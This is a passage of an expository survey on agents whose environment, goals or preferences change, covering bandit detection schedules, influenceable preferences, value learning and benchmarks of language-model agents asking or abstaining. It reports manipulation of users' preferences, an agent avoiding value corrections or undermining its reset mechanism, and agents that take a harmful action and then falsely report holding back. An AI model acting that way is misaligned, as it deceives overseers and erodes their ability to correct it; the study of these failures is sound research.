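| CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB | T, M and the smallest change to detect | √(MT) |
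| GLR-klUCB | Neither M nor the size of changes | √(MT) if the changes are few and large |
| AdSwitch | Neither M nor the size of changes | √(MT), but with far more computation |

A detector can find a change only in an arm the agent is using. In a stable problem, UCB tries inferior arms less and less often, so an arm could improve without the agent noticing. Most detection algorithms therefore make the agent try every arm from time to time. AdSwitch, for example, retests arms it has ruled out, with longer tests for smaller changes.

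### What it costs not to check

A short calculation shows how often to make these extra tries. Suppose that a check costs 1, that it always reveals whether the best arm has changed, and that each step on the wrong arm also costs 1. If the agent spreads N checks evenly over T steps, it can miss a change for about T/N steps. With one change, the total cost is at most about

N + T/N.

The derivative, 1 − T/N², is zero at N = √T, where the total is 2√T. With several changes the delay occurs once for each, so C changes cost N + CT/N, which is least at N = √(CT). For T = 10,000:

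| Checks | Total cost with no change | With one change | With four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 4,010 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 | 850 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 200 | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,040 |

An agent that expects one change should make 100 checks, for a total of 200, and one that expects four should make 200, for a total of 400. Doubling or halving the best number adds only 25% to the total, so a rough estimate of the rate of change is good enough. (The Tileworld experiments also found that agents should reconsider more often in faster worlds.)

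These totals assume the worst timing. A single change at a random moment goes unnoticed for only half as long on average, so the agent could make 71 checks for an expected total of 141. The totals also assume that one look is enough to detect a change. If the results are noisy, each check takes many looks, as comparing two similar actions does, so the agent should make fewer checks.

*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) proposes a schedule for an agent that doesn't know how many changes to expect. The agent tries every arm often at first, then less and less often, and restarts the schedule whenever a detector raises an alarm. With two arms and a simple choice of the method's one parameter, the rounds of checks begin at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The agent has made 100 rounds by step 10,000, which is the best number if there is one change. Li and colleagues prove that the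 schedule keeps regret close to the best possible order when combined with either of two detectors. In their simulations, it generally beat checking at a constant rate.

The agent still does worse when it doesn't know the number of changes. Suppose four changes divide the 10,000 steps into five equal periods and the agent detects each change at its next check. It makes about 45 rounds in each period, or 224 in all, and can miss each change for about 89 steps, so its rounds and missed steps total about 580. An agent that knew to expect four changes would have a total of 400.

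### Why low regret in a stable world means slow detection

An agent that makes only 10 checks looks excellent if nothing changes, because it loses 10 where a more careful agent loses 100. Garivier and Moulines prove that some such weakness is unavoidable. Take any policy and any stable problem in which its expected regret is R. Provided that it tries some inferior arm neither too rarely nor too often for the proof to work, there is a version of the problem, with at most two changes, in which its expected regret is at least

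C × T/R,

where C depends on the arms' rewards. In the changed version, that inferior arm becomes the best for a while and then returns to normal. If the agent tries the arm only 10 times in 10,000 steps, there must be stretches of about 1,000 steps in which it would miss the change.

No policy can therefore keep its regret below the order of √T in both the stable and the changed versions of the problem. UCB's regret grows only as log T in the stable version, so it must grow at least as fast as T/log T in the changed one. With C = 1 and 10,000 steps, an agent with a regret of 100 in the stable version could have a regret as low as 100 in the changed one, while an agent with a regret of 9 in the stable version would have at least 1,100 in the changed one.

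Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out the trade-off up to constant factors for one family of noiseless problems. Arm 1, the incumbent, always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the other n arms, the challengers, starts at 1/2 − g, where g is at most 1/2. Either nothing changes, or at some step a single challenger rises to 1/2 + g and stays there. The agent knows all of this in advance except whether a change will happen, when, and to which challenger.

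Let r be the most expected regret that a designer will accept if nothing changes. The theorem holds for any r from 0 to gT, as long as T is at least 16 times the number of arms. The lowest worst-case regret that any policy can then guarantee when there is a change is, up to constant factors,

min{gT, g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn)}.

With one challenger, g = 1/2 and 10,000 steps, the formula gives:

| Accepted regret if nothing changes | Regret if the challenger improves |
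|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 505 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 55 |

A simple policy achieves this trade-off. At each step, the agent tries a random challenger with a small fixed probability and stays with that arm if it sees an improvement. If the probability is 1 in 100, the agent makes about 100 checks, losing 1/2 on each, and waits about 100 steps to notice a change, so it loses at most 100 on average. This is the earlier calculation with both losses halved. Accepting a regret of more than about 50 gains almost nothing, and an agent that actually lost 500 on checks could lose about another 500 if a change came late.

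In the proof of the lower bound, the agent's observations are the same as if nothing had changed until it next tries the improved challenger, so it behaves the same way until then. If it tries the challenger only a few times, the gaps between tries are long, and a change at the start of a gap goes unnoticed until the gap ends.

The table shows the shape of the trade-off better than its exact size. For an accepted regret of 5, Zhang proves a minimum of about 57, while the simple policy guarantees 505. The lower bound also applies to any policy designed for a wider range of problems that includes this family, because the policy could face a problem from this family. The simple policy's guarantee doesn't extend to that wider range because it relies on there being only one improvement, after which the agent can stop checking. Zhang describes the conflict between low stable regret and quick detection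 as already well known, and contributes the noiseless case and a policy that matches the bound.

### Changes that produce no surprise

An agent that reconsiders when a prediction fails, as in goal-driven autonomy, can react much faster than one that reconsiders on a schedule. If reply B's success rate falls from 70% to 20%, an agent with the 20-against-20 test would typically raise an alarm after little more than a dozen customers, while one that checks every 100 steps might carry on much longer.

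But suppose the update leaves B at 70% and raises A to 90%. The agent is sending B, expects 70% and sees 70%, so it has no reason to reconsider. Over the next 1,000 customers, it fails to solve about 200 complaints that A would have solved. Zhang's family is the clearest case of this, because the incumbent's reward never changes. An agent there that checked only when surprised would never check, and could lose 5,000 in reward over 10,000 steps.

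An agent can wait for surprising results instead of making extra checks if every change shows up in what it is already doing. Besson and colleagues cite one algorithm for problems where all the arms change noticeably at once and another for problems where arms can only get worse. Neither makes extra checks, and both can keep regret to the order of log T. Zhang notes that the guarantees of detectors for more general problems also often depend on changes being large enough, or far enough apart, for the detector to find.

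An agent can also detect a change that shouldn't affect its choice. Suppose a holiday brings in unusually difficult complaints, and the success rates fall from 50% to 40% for A and from 70% to 60% for B. B is still better by 20 points, but a detector that follows B's average might make the agent discard everything it has learned. *Generalized non-stationary bandits* (Manegueu, Carpentier and Yu, 2021) therefore tests for changes in the gaps between arms, and restarts only when a gap has changed enough that an inferior arm could have become the best. The agent still has to retest arms it has ruled out. This approach also works for some gradual changes. If each arm's average follows a small number of straight lines or simple curves, regret grows roughly as √T, much slower than the T^(2/3) for arbitrary gradual change.

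Using both scheduled checks and surprise seems right whenever the agent can afford the checks, and most of the detection algorithms already do so.

### Checking an objective

The √T rule does not transfer directly to objectives, so an agent with 10,000 steps should not necessarily reconsider its goal 100 times. In a bandit, the reward remains the standard throughout, and only the arms' payoffs change. Trying an arm is informative because the agent sees the payoff that matters.

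Suppose the help-desk manager has told the agent that she wants problems solved, and that she counts closed tickets only to measure this. At first the tickets are easy, so a fast step solves a problem and is worth 1 to her, compared with 0.6 for a careful step. Then a new product brings harder faults. A fast step now closes a ticket without solving the problem, which is worth −1 to her, while a careful step is still worth 0.6. Her goal hasn't changed, but careful steps now serve it better than fast ones.

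As in the original backlog example, the agent can't learn about the change from the count, so trying careful work more often would only lower the count. A detector wouldn't help either, because none of the numbers the agent sees have changed.

Checking the objective is like trying an arm in a bandit problem only if the result depends on whether the objective still serves its purpose. The agent could phone a few customers, ask the manager to review a sample of closed tickets, or track how many customers write back about the same fault. With the last option, the agent could also predict that number and investigate when it is higher than expected.

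If each such check adds a loss of 4, the earlier calculation applies with different numbers. After the change, each fast step again loses 1.6 compared with careful work, so an agent that makes N checks in T steps loses at most about 4N + 1.6T/N. For 10,000 steps, 63 checks minimize this bound at about 506, while an agent that never checked could lose 16,000. For 100 steps, 6 checks minimize it at about 51, compared with a possible loss of 160 without checks.

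An agent that is already working carefully should check less often. If the faults become easy again, it loses only 0.4 per step by continuing to work carefully, so it needs half as many checks.

These schedules protect against a change that comes at the worst moment, which may be too cautious for a short job in a stable workplace. Suppose a change is equally likely at any of the 100 steps if it comes at all. A check halfway through catches it half the time and saves 50 steps at 1.6 units each, so it saves an average of 40 units if a change is certain to come. The check itself uses 4 units, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a change is above 10%. The agent therefore needs an estimate of how often its objective stops serving its purpose. The count can't provide that estimate or reveal the change, so the estimate has to come from someone with experience of similar jobs or from checks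 the agent has already made.

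## When preferences change or the possibilities cannot be listed

Measuring regret requires a benchmark and a single reward function that scores both the benchmark and the agent. Non-stationary bandit problems still meet these requirements, because only the payoffs change. But if the help-desk manager starts to want something different halfway through the job, there are two reward functions, and they may give the agent's work different scores. And if possibilities that nobody has listed keep arising during the job, there may be no best way of doing it to use as the benchmark.

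### When the agent changes what a person wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions, to people whose preferences change. An ordinary MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a single reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A dynamic-reward MDP adds a set of "cognitive states" θ, which cover anything that affects how a person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Because an action can change the person as well as the world, the transition rule gives the probability of the next state and cognitive state (s′, θ′) given the current ones (s, θ) and the action a.

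In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural views if the system does nothing. With his natural views, Bob values being shown a theory at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way and that he starts with his natural views. Over 10 steps, the totals are:

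| Whose preferences do the scoring | Always show theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him the theories has a net benefit by the third step. If every step is scored by his final preferences, it has a net benefit even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. More data about Bob wouldn't help, because in the model the system already knows all his possible preferences and how they change.

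Most people would probably side with Bob as he was at the start, but initial preferences can also be a poor guide. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that scores by his initial preferences will keep him that way, and if he recovers, it will turn him back into one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10.

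Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose which of a user's changing preferences to score a system by, without stating the choice. A recommender system that learns from clicks is roughly scored by the preferences users have at each step. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to scoring it by the preferences they have at the end, which may help explain why such models flatter their users.

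The help-desk agent has a similar opportunity. Suppose the manager wants solved problems, but a chart of closed tickets would persuade her to want closed tickets instead. If sending the chart takes one step and is worth 0, the agent can work fast for the other 99 steps and earn 99 by her new preferences, compared with 60 for careful work throughout. By her original preferences, that fast work is worth −99. The agent was right to follow her when she changed her mind because a large customer threatened to leave, but it is much less clear that it should follow a change it caused.

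### Eight ways to score changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have when preferences change, and find a fault in each:

| What the agent maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's preferences at each step | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Reward by their final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays sooner |
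| Reward by their initial preferences | Old preferences get locked in, and the person may end up unhappy |
| Reward by the preferences they would have had without the agent | The agent can't help them develop better ones, and still pushes the would-be poet into poetry |
| Reward at each step, with no effect allowed on how preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only course left |
| Reward on the next step only | Some manipulation pays at once, and the agent can't plan ahead |
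| Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every possible set of preferences | Doing nothing may be the only course that qualifies |

The last objective is one of the paper's own proposals. The agent must pick a policy that passes the objective's test and that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, which might include a good teacher's. In Bob's case it allows no influence, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy theory.

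Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't remove the problem. A system that plans one step ahead will show clickbait because people click on it. One that plans further ahead can predict that clickbait will make people lose trust in its recommendations, but it can also gain from manipulation that takes longer to work. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of models in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. In these models, an agent that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, and plans far enough ahead, will cause the change if the changed person can get a higher average reward than the original person ever could.

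These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The definitions also rely on knowing how a person would have developed without the agent, which is hard to determine when the person uses it every day. More fundamentally, the same rewards and transition rule can also describe good influence. Many people would approve if the system coaxed Bob into exercise that he hated at first and later enjoyed, but no formula that uses only those inputs can tell the two cases apart. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

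### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its values from people can also influence what they teach it without changing their minds. It can choose whom to ask, ask leading questions, or wait until the person is tired. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) works out when an agent would have a reason to do this.

His example, taken from a comedy sketch, is an agent that thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will choose the deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on its current values. If it asks and follows the answer, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

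Now suppose the agent's designers have it judge its future actions by its present, undecided values. One cake counts as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5, whatever the answer turns out to be. Asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong warns that designers could easily make this mistake without noticing.

Fixing that problem leaves a subtler one. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, it would give something up to ask. A Bayesian agent can't end up in this position with ordinary facts, because if it knows what the evidence will be, it has already changed its beliefs. Armstrong proposes the same condition for values. Whatever action the agent takes,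 the probability it expects to assign later to each set of values must equal the probability it assigns now.

Even that condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. If it asks which thing is right, it will hear that it's the one it can make only one of. Cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But hearing the answer reduces the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it again prefers not to ask. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make. An agent that satisfies this stronger version gains nothing by avoiding an answer or by seeking one. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he thinks the condition may be too strong to be useful.

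His alternative compensates the agent for changing its values. When a new utility function, v, replaces the old one, u, the agent's score becomes

v − E[v if the change happens] + E[u if it doesn't].

In the earlier reset example, the help-desk agent expects a value of 100 under its old objective if the manager leaves it alone, and 60 under the new one if she resets it. The compensation subtracts the 60 and adds the 100, so the agent expects 60 − 60 + 100 = 100 after a reset. It expects the same value without a reset, so it has no reason to resist one.

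The agent also has no reason to help the manager reset it, so it won't protect the mechanism that lets her do so, and it could create other agents that lack the mechanism. It will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later to make a tiny gain now. The compensation makes the agent neutral about changes to its own values, so if those values already include satisfying the manager's current wishes, it could still gain by sending her the chart.

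### Exploring without end

An agent can also lack a fixed benchmark even when its reward function never changes. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student who guesses the digits of π. A teacher rewards a correct run of digits and penalizes a wrong one, and both amounts increase with the length of the run. If the rewards have an upper limit, then once repeating the digits already learned is the best choice, it remains the best choice forever. Without a limit, the student may always have more to gain by learning another digit.

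The formal version replaces the digits with an unknown sequence of whole numbers. In one case, an agent that knows the first k numbers earns 2^k per step by repeating them. If it also guesses the next number, it has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. A correct guess earns 2^(k+1), and a wrong one loses 2^k.

A guess therefore loses 0.25 × 2^k on average, which is 1.25 × 2^k worse than repeating what the agent knows. But it also has a 1 in 4 chance of adding 2^k to what the agent can earn on every later step, an average gain of 0.25 × 2^k per step. The total gain exceeds the loss if more than 5 steps remain. This threshold is the same however many numbers the agent knows, whereas in an ordinary bandit, exploring becomes less valuable as the agent learns.

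On an endless job, the same calculation favours guessing at every step, but an agent that only ever guessed would lose on average at every step and never use what it had learned. Arumugam and colleagues prove that neither always exploring nor stopping for good is optimal, and conclude that the agent has to randomise between exploring and using what it knows. They conjecture that it should explore on about half its steps, however long it has been running. On a job of known length, an agent that can vary its rate of exploration would do better to stop guessing near the end, so a constant rate makes sense mainly when the job has no known end.

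The result depends on rewards that can grow without limit. A help desk can't solve more problems than its customers have, so its agent should eventually stop experimenting if nothing changes. Arumugam and colleagues reply that some tasks, such as answering a question well, may have no known upper limit. A task might also have so many possible improvements that the job ends before the agent runs out of them.

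*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) examines how an agent that can't learn everything should choose which information is worth the effort of acquiring. Arumugam and colleagues suggest giving the agent a learning target, a modest body of knowledge that would improve its behaviour without making it nearly optimal. The target changes as the agent becomes more competent. They tested this on the first two digits of π. A standard agent tried only complete two-digit answers and needed up to 90 attempts, while an agent that aimed for the first digit and then the second needed at most 20. The test didn't involve endless actions or unlimited rewards, so it supports learning in stages but provides no evidence about endless exploration.

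When an agent's learning target changes, its plan changes but its objective stays the same. The help-desk agent might first learn to tell login faults from billing questions, then learn which reply works best for each kind of login fault. It would still be trying to solve as many problems as possible.

### Judging an agent without a best policy

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that researchers rely too much on the idea of a best policy. It objects to four conventions: modelling the world as an MDP, trying to produce a finished policy, scoring agents by expected total reward, and testing them on tasks that restart. If a fixed best policy exists, an agent that finds it can stop learning, so such a task can't show whether the agent would keep learning when it needed to. The real world is also far more complex than any agent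 in it, so it will keep seeming to the agent to change unpredictably. Because the world never restarts, nobody can estimate an agent's expected total reward by running it repeatedly from the same point.

Their replacement is hindsight rationality. It asks whether the agent would have gained from some systematic change to its own behaviour, called a deviation. "Use policy π whatever you were going to do" is a simple example. For a deviation φ, the regret over T steps is

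ρ(φ) = (1/T) × Σₜ [Gₜ(φ) − Gₜ].

Here Gₜ is the reward the agent can expect over a certain number of future steps from the situation it has actually reached at step t, with later rewards counting for less. Gₜ(φ) is the same quantity if the agent applies the deviation φ from then on. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero.

The earlier agent sends reply B to all 100 customers, although a software update halfway through makes reply A the better one. Suppose we look ten customers ahead and count them all equally. At a typical moment, switching to A would lose about 2 solved complaints before the update and gain about 2 after it, so the average regret is roughly zero even though the agent never adapted. But if the agent can see the software version, another deviation is to send B on the old version and A on the new one. That changes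 nothing before the update and gains about 2 solved complaints after it, so the average regret is about 1. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on which deviations it includes, and that depends on what the agent can observe.

Bowling and Elelimy respond to three objections to measuring an agent's regret. The first is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned, because the agent never tried it. They reply that an agent that chooses its policies with enough randomness can estimate this from its own record. The second is that the deviation, if applied from the start, would have led the agent into different situations. They accept this, and deliberately measure what the agent would have preferred in the situations it did reach. The third is that the measure can't rank agents, because two agents will reach different situations, and lower regret in one set of situations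 doesn't make an agent better than one with higher regret in another. They agree, and recommend the measure mainly for judging whether an agent is adapting well.

In an earlier paper, *The Partially Observable History Process*, Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021) called repetition a key requirement of hindsight rationality and applied the concept only to tasks that run in rounds. The newer proposal does not need rounds because it treats every moment as the start of a new world.

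That means it gives little weight to irreversible mistakes, like the earlier standard that compares an agent only with what is still possible. Over 10,000 steps, the one step when the help-desk agent could have chosen not to erase the customer database has almost no effect on the average. Hindsight rationality doesn't require a best policy, but it still requires knowing what the manager wants, because calculating the returns takes a fixed reward function.

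### Goals chosen after the agent has seen its data

An agent whose goal changes in response to what it has learned also has a statistical problem. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study an agent that performs a long series of short tasks in one environment. Before each task, the agent receives a reward function as its goal, and it uses all its observations so far to estimate where its actions will lead. In the family of environments they analyse, goals fixed before the first task cause no extra regret, but regret increases if an adversary who knows the environment chooses each goal after seeing the agent's data.

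Small errors in probability estimates usually cancel out, but someone who knows about them can choose a goal for which they add up. Suppose an agent has estimated the probabilities of 100 outcomes, and each estimate is too high or too low, at random, by the same small amount, e. If a goal fixed in advance rewards 50 of the outcomes, their errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 7e. A goal chosen afterwards can reward only the outcomes the agent underestimated, for a total error of about 50e.

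Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, in an environment with S states, such an adversary can increase any agent's regret by a factor of about S^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor is about √S for agents that don't treat past goals as evidence. Past goals are evidence because an adversary who knows the environment reveals something about it by choosing them. With 256 states, the two factors are about 4 and 16.

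These are worst cases, in which the adversary also chooses where the agent starts each task. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the problem can also arise without an adversary, when an agent sets its own goals from its own data. One standard method, which keeps a separate margin of error for each goal's value, can then permanently stop choosing the best action. Using a wider margin that covers every possible goal at once avoids this, but gives a weaker guarantee if the goal never changes.

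Suppose the help-desk agent searches its records for a new goal that its present methods seem to serve well. It will probably do worse on that goal than the records suggest, because it chose the goal for its good results in those records. It should test the goal on new tickets before relying on the estimate from its records.

### Is any fixed list of objectives enough?

The models in this section still represent a goal as a reward or utility function. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed representation of human values will be enough for a highly capable, autonomous system. One of his three reasons is that records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. The help-desk manager might pick "closed tickets" from a menu out of conviction, haste or habit, and the record would look the same. Another reason is that some values, such as liberty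 and equality, may have no common scale, in which case no utility function can represent them completely.

The third reason is that a system's own work can change what its goals mean. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original goal doesn't specify which because the developers didn't need to distinguish the two when they wrote it.

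Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that these remedies undermine one another. For instance, a designer can keep several objectives separate to avoid putting them on one scale, but the meanings of those objectives may then change. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every possible remedy must fail. He also criticizes assistance games because they model the machine as uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assume that she has one.

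One natural reply is that an agent doesn't need a complete list if it starts with a broad range of possibilities and people keep correcting it. This fails if the agent gives the right objective no probability, as the off-switch debate showed. Spizzirri sees two versions of the reply as improvements: regular retraining, and Stuart Russell's proposal to combine uncertainty with human correction. But he says that retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system pursues until the next update, and that Russell's agent can't question the form in which it represents values. Spizzirri wants systems whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, and which can revise the concepts they use to interpret those values.

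For limited tasks, the reply seems stronger than Spizzirri suggests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that frequent updates can keep even an incomplete proxy useful if the agent does no needless damage between updates. Spizzirri also says that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring, which describes most help desks. His alternative is so far only a proposal. He admits that such a system might develop values unlike ours, that somebody might manipulate its development, and that it would be at least as hard to check as a fixed specification.

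However, the agent may influence the people who provide continued input. In another of Spizzirri's examples, an assistant wins users' trust, so they approve actions they would once have refused. If the help-desk manager sees only the agent's charts, she can give it new instructions every morning without ever correcting its mistake. She would do better to ask someone who doesn't read the agent's reports to phone a few customers each week.

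## How language-model agents ask, stop and switch goals

Most of the agents described so far exist only as mathematical models, which calculate the value of a question before asking it. Agents built on language models must also decide whether to ask, but they usually do so without this calculation. Researchers have tested how well these agents decide by giving them incomplete instructions, assigning them impossible tasks and having simulated users change goals partway through a conversation.

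### How quickly an answer loses its value

In the help-desk example, the manager's answer loses value at a steady rate as the job goes on. The loss is less even in real tasks, because a wrong guess at the start can spoil most of the later work. Gulati and colleagues measured this loss by supplying missing information themselves at set points in an agent's run.

The study used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked some detail about the goal (such as the output format), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint (such as the dates to cover) or the context. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can repair faults in real code.

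The researchers first counted how many actions an agent needed with full instructions. They then withheld the detail and either supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions or never supplied it. The agent couldn't ask questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas, with more than 6,000 runs in total. In the table, a case is one task attempted by one model, and it counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

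| Benchmark and missing detail | Cases | Full instructions | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
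| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did nearly as well as agents with full instructions, but by 70% learning it no longer helped. Details about inputs became less useful more gradually. An agent can often find the right table by searching a database, but it can't find out which file format the user wants that way.

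Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the gain from learning the detail at time t, and let C(t) be the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on that detail. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 0.40. If three quarters of the agent's work already depends on a guess about the goal, learning it at that point can add at most 0.10. That happens to equal the gain at 30%, but the match doesn't confirm the bound, because the paper argues for how that share should grow without measuring it separately.

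The bound also assumes that an agent can't redo work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% still got 0.25 of a possible gain of 0.37. If the bound held there, no more than about a third of their actions could have depended on the goal by then, which is hard to believe when the goal is supposed to shape everything. Some agents probably went back and rewrote their code. (Some of these tasks also take only one action, so all five conditions supplied the detail at the same moment.)

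According to the paper's abstract, supplying any kind of information after the middle of a run is worse than never supplying it. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, because all four kinds of information still helped when supplied 70% or 90% of the way through a run. Constraints, for example, raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.74 at 70% and to 0.68 at 90%. The best support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 when inputs were supplied at 90% and 0.33 when they were never supplied, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

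The other results also rest on few cases. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 represents a drop from 14 successes to 9 out of 18, and the cases aren't independent, because several models attempted the same tasks. On MCP-Atlas, the 10% point of a run is the first or second action, and in the shortest tasks the 10% and 30% points fall on the same action. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal partway through never helped, although even agents with full instructions succeeded in only 20% of those cases. The advice to settle the goal within the first few actions is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one benchmark.

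### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask a simulated user questions. In the prompt, they warned the agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

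The paper concludes that no model asks about goals early enough, but it applies a deadline from other benchmarks to these sessions. On TheAgentCompany, early answers about the goal showed no benefit. Asking more didn't guarantee success, since Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created the pool of incomplete tasks that the 84 came from. When they let the same three models ask questions on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs. A claim such as "this model never asks" may therefore not hold with a different prompt or set of tasks.

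Agents that could ask about missing details regained much of their lost performance, but usually not all of it. Pu and colleagues removed details from 100 MCP-Atlas tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with full instructions. Its success rate fell to 47% without the details and rose to 78% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions, but on this benchmark it gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking while Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing, so frequent questions aren't always wasteful.

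Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent to handle than no mention of a file. The agent may notice when its instructions omit the file, but a vague phrase can lead it to assume that it knows which file the user means. The help-desk manager's instruction to "reduce the backlog" could mislead an agent in the same way, because it sounds complete.

### Recognising when not to act

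Asking is useful only if the agent stops long enough to use the answer. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent gets a pair right only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the flawed one. Agents that always act or always refuse therefore score zero, and an agent that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

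Scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. If success on the two tasks in a pair were independent, a typical model would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591). The actual average was 45.7%, so a model's skill at doing a task is a poor predictor of whether it will notice that it shouldn't do it.

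Different models can also make opposite mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash handled 91.7% of sound tasks correctly but held back on only 43.6% of flawed ones. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on flawed tasks (79.0%) than on sound ones (76.5%).

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 got 49.6% of pairs right, GPT-5.1 40.6% and GPT-5.5 52.5%. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more often, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back.

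Agents found it easiest to stop when they lacked a necessary tool and hardest when sources disagreed. When a problem emerged only during a task, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. In goal-driven autonomy terms, these agents saw the discrepancy but did not form a new goal in response.

An agent should be most cautious before an action it can't undo. These agents held back about as often when a task would change something (58.5%) as when it only called for information (61.8%). In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent took the harmful action and then falsely reported that it had held back, which would leave the user unaware that anything needed fixing.

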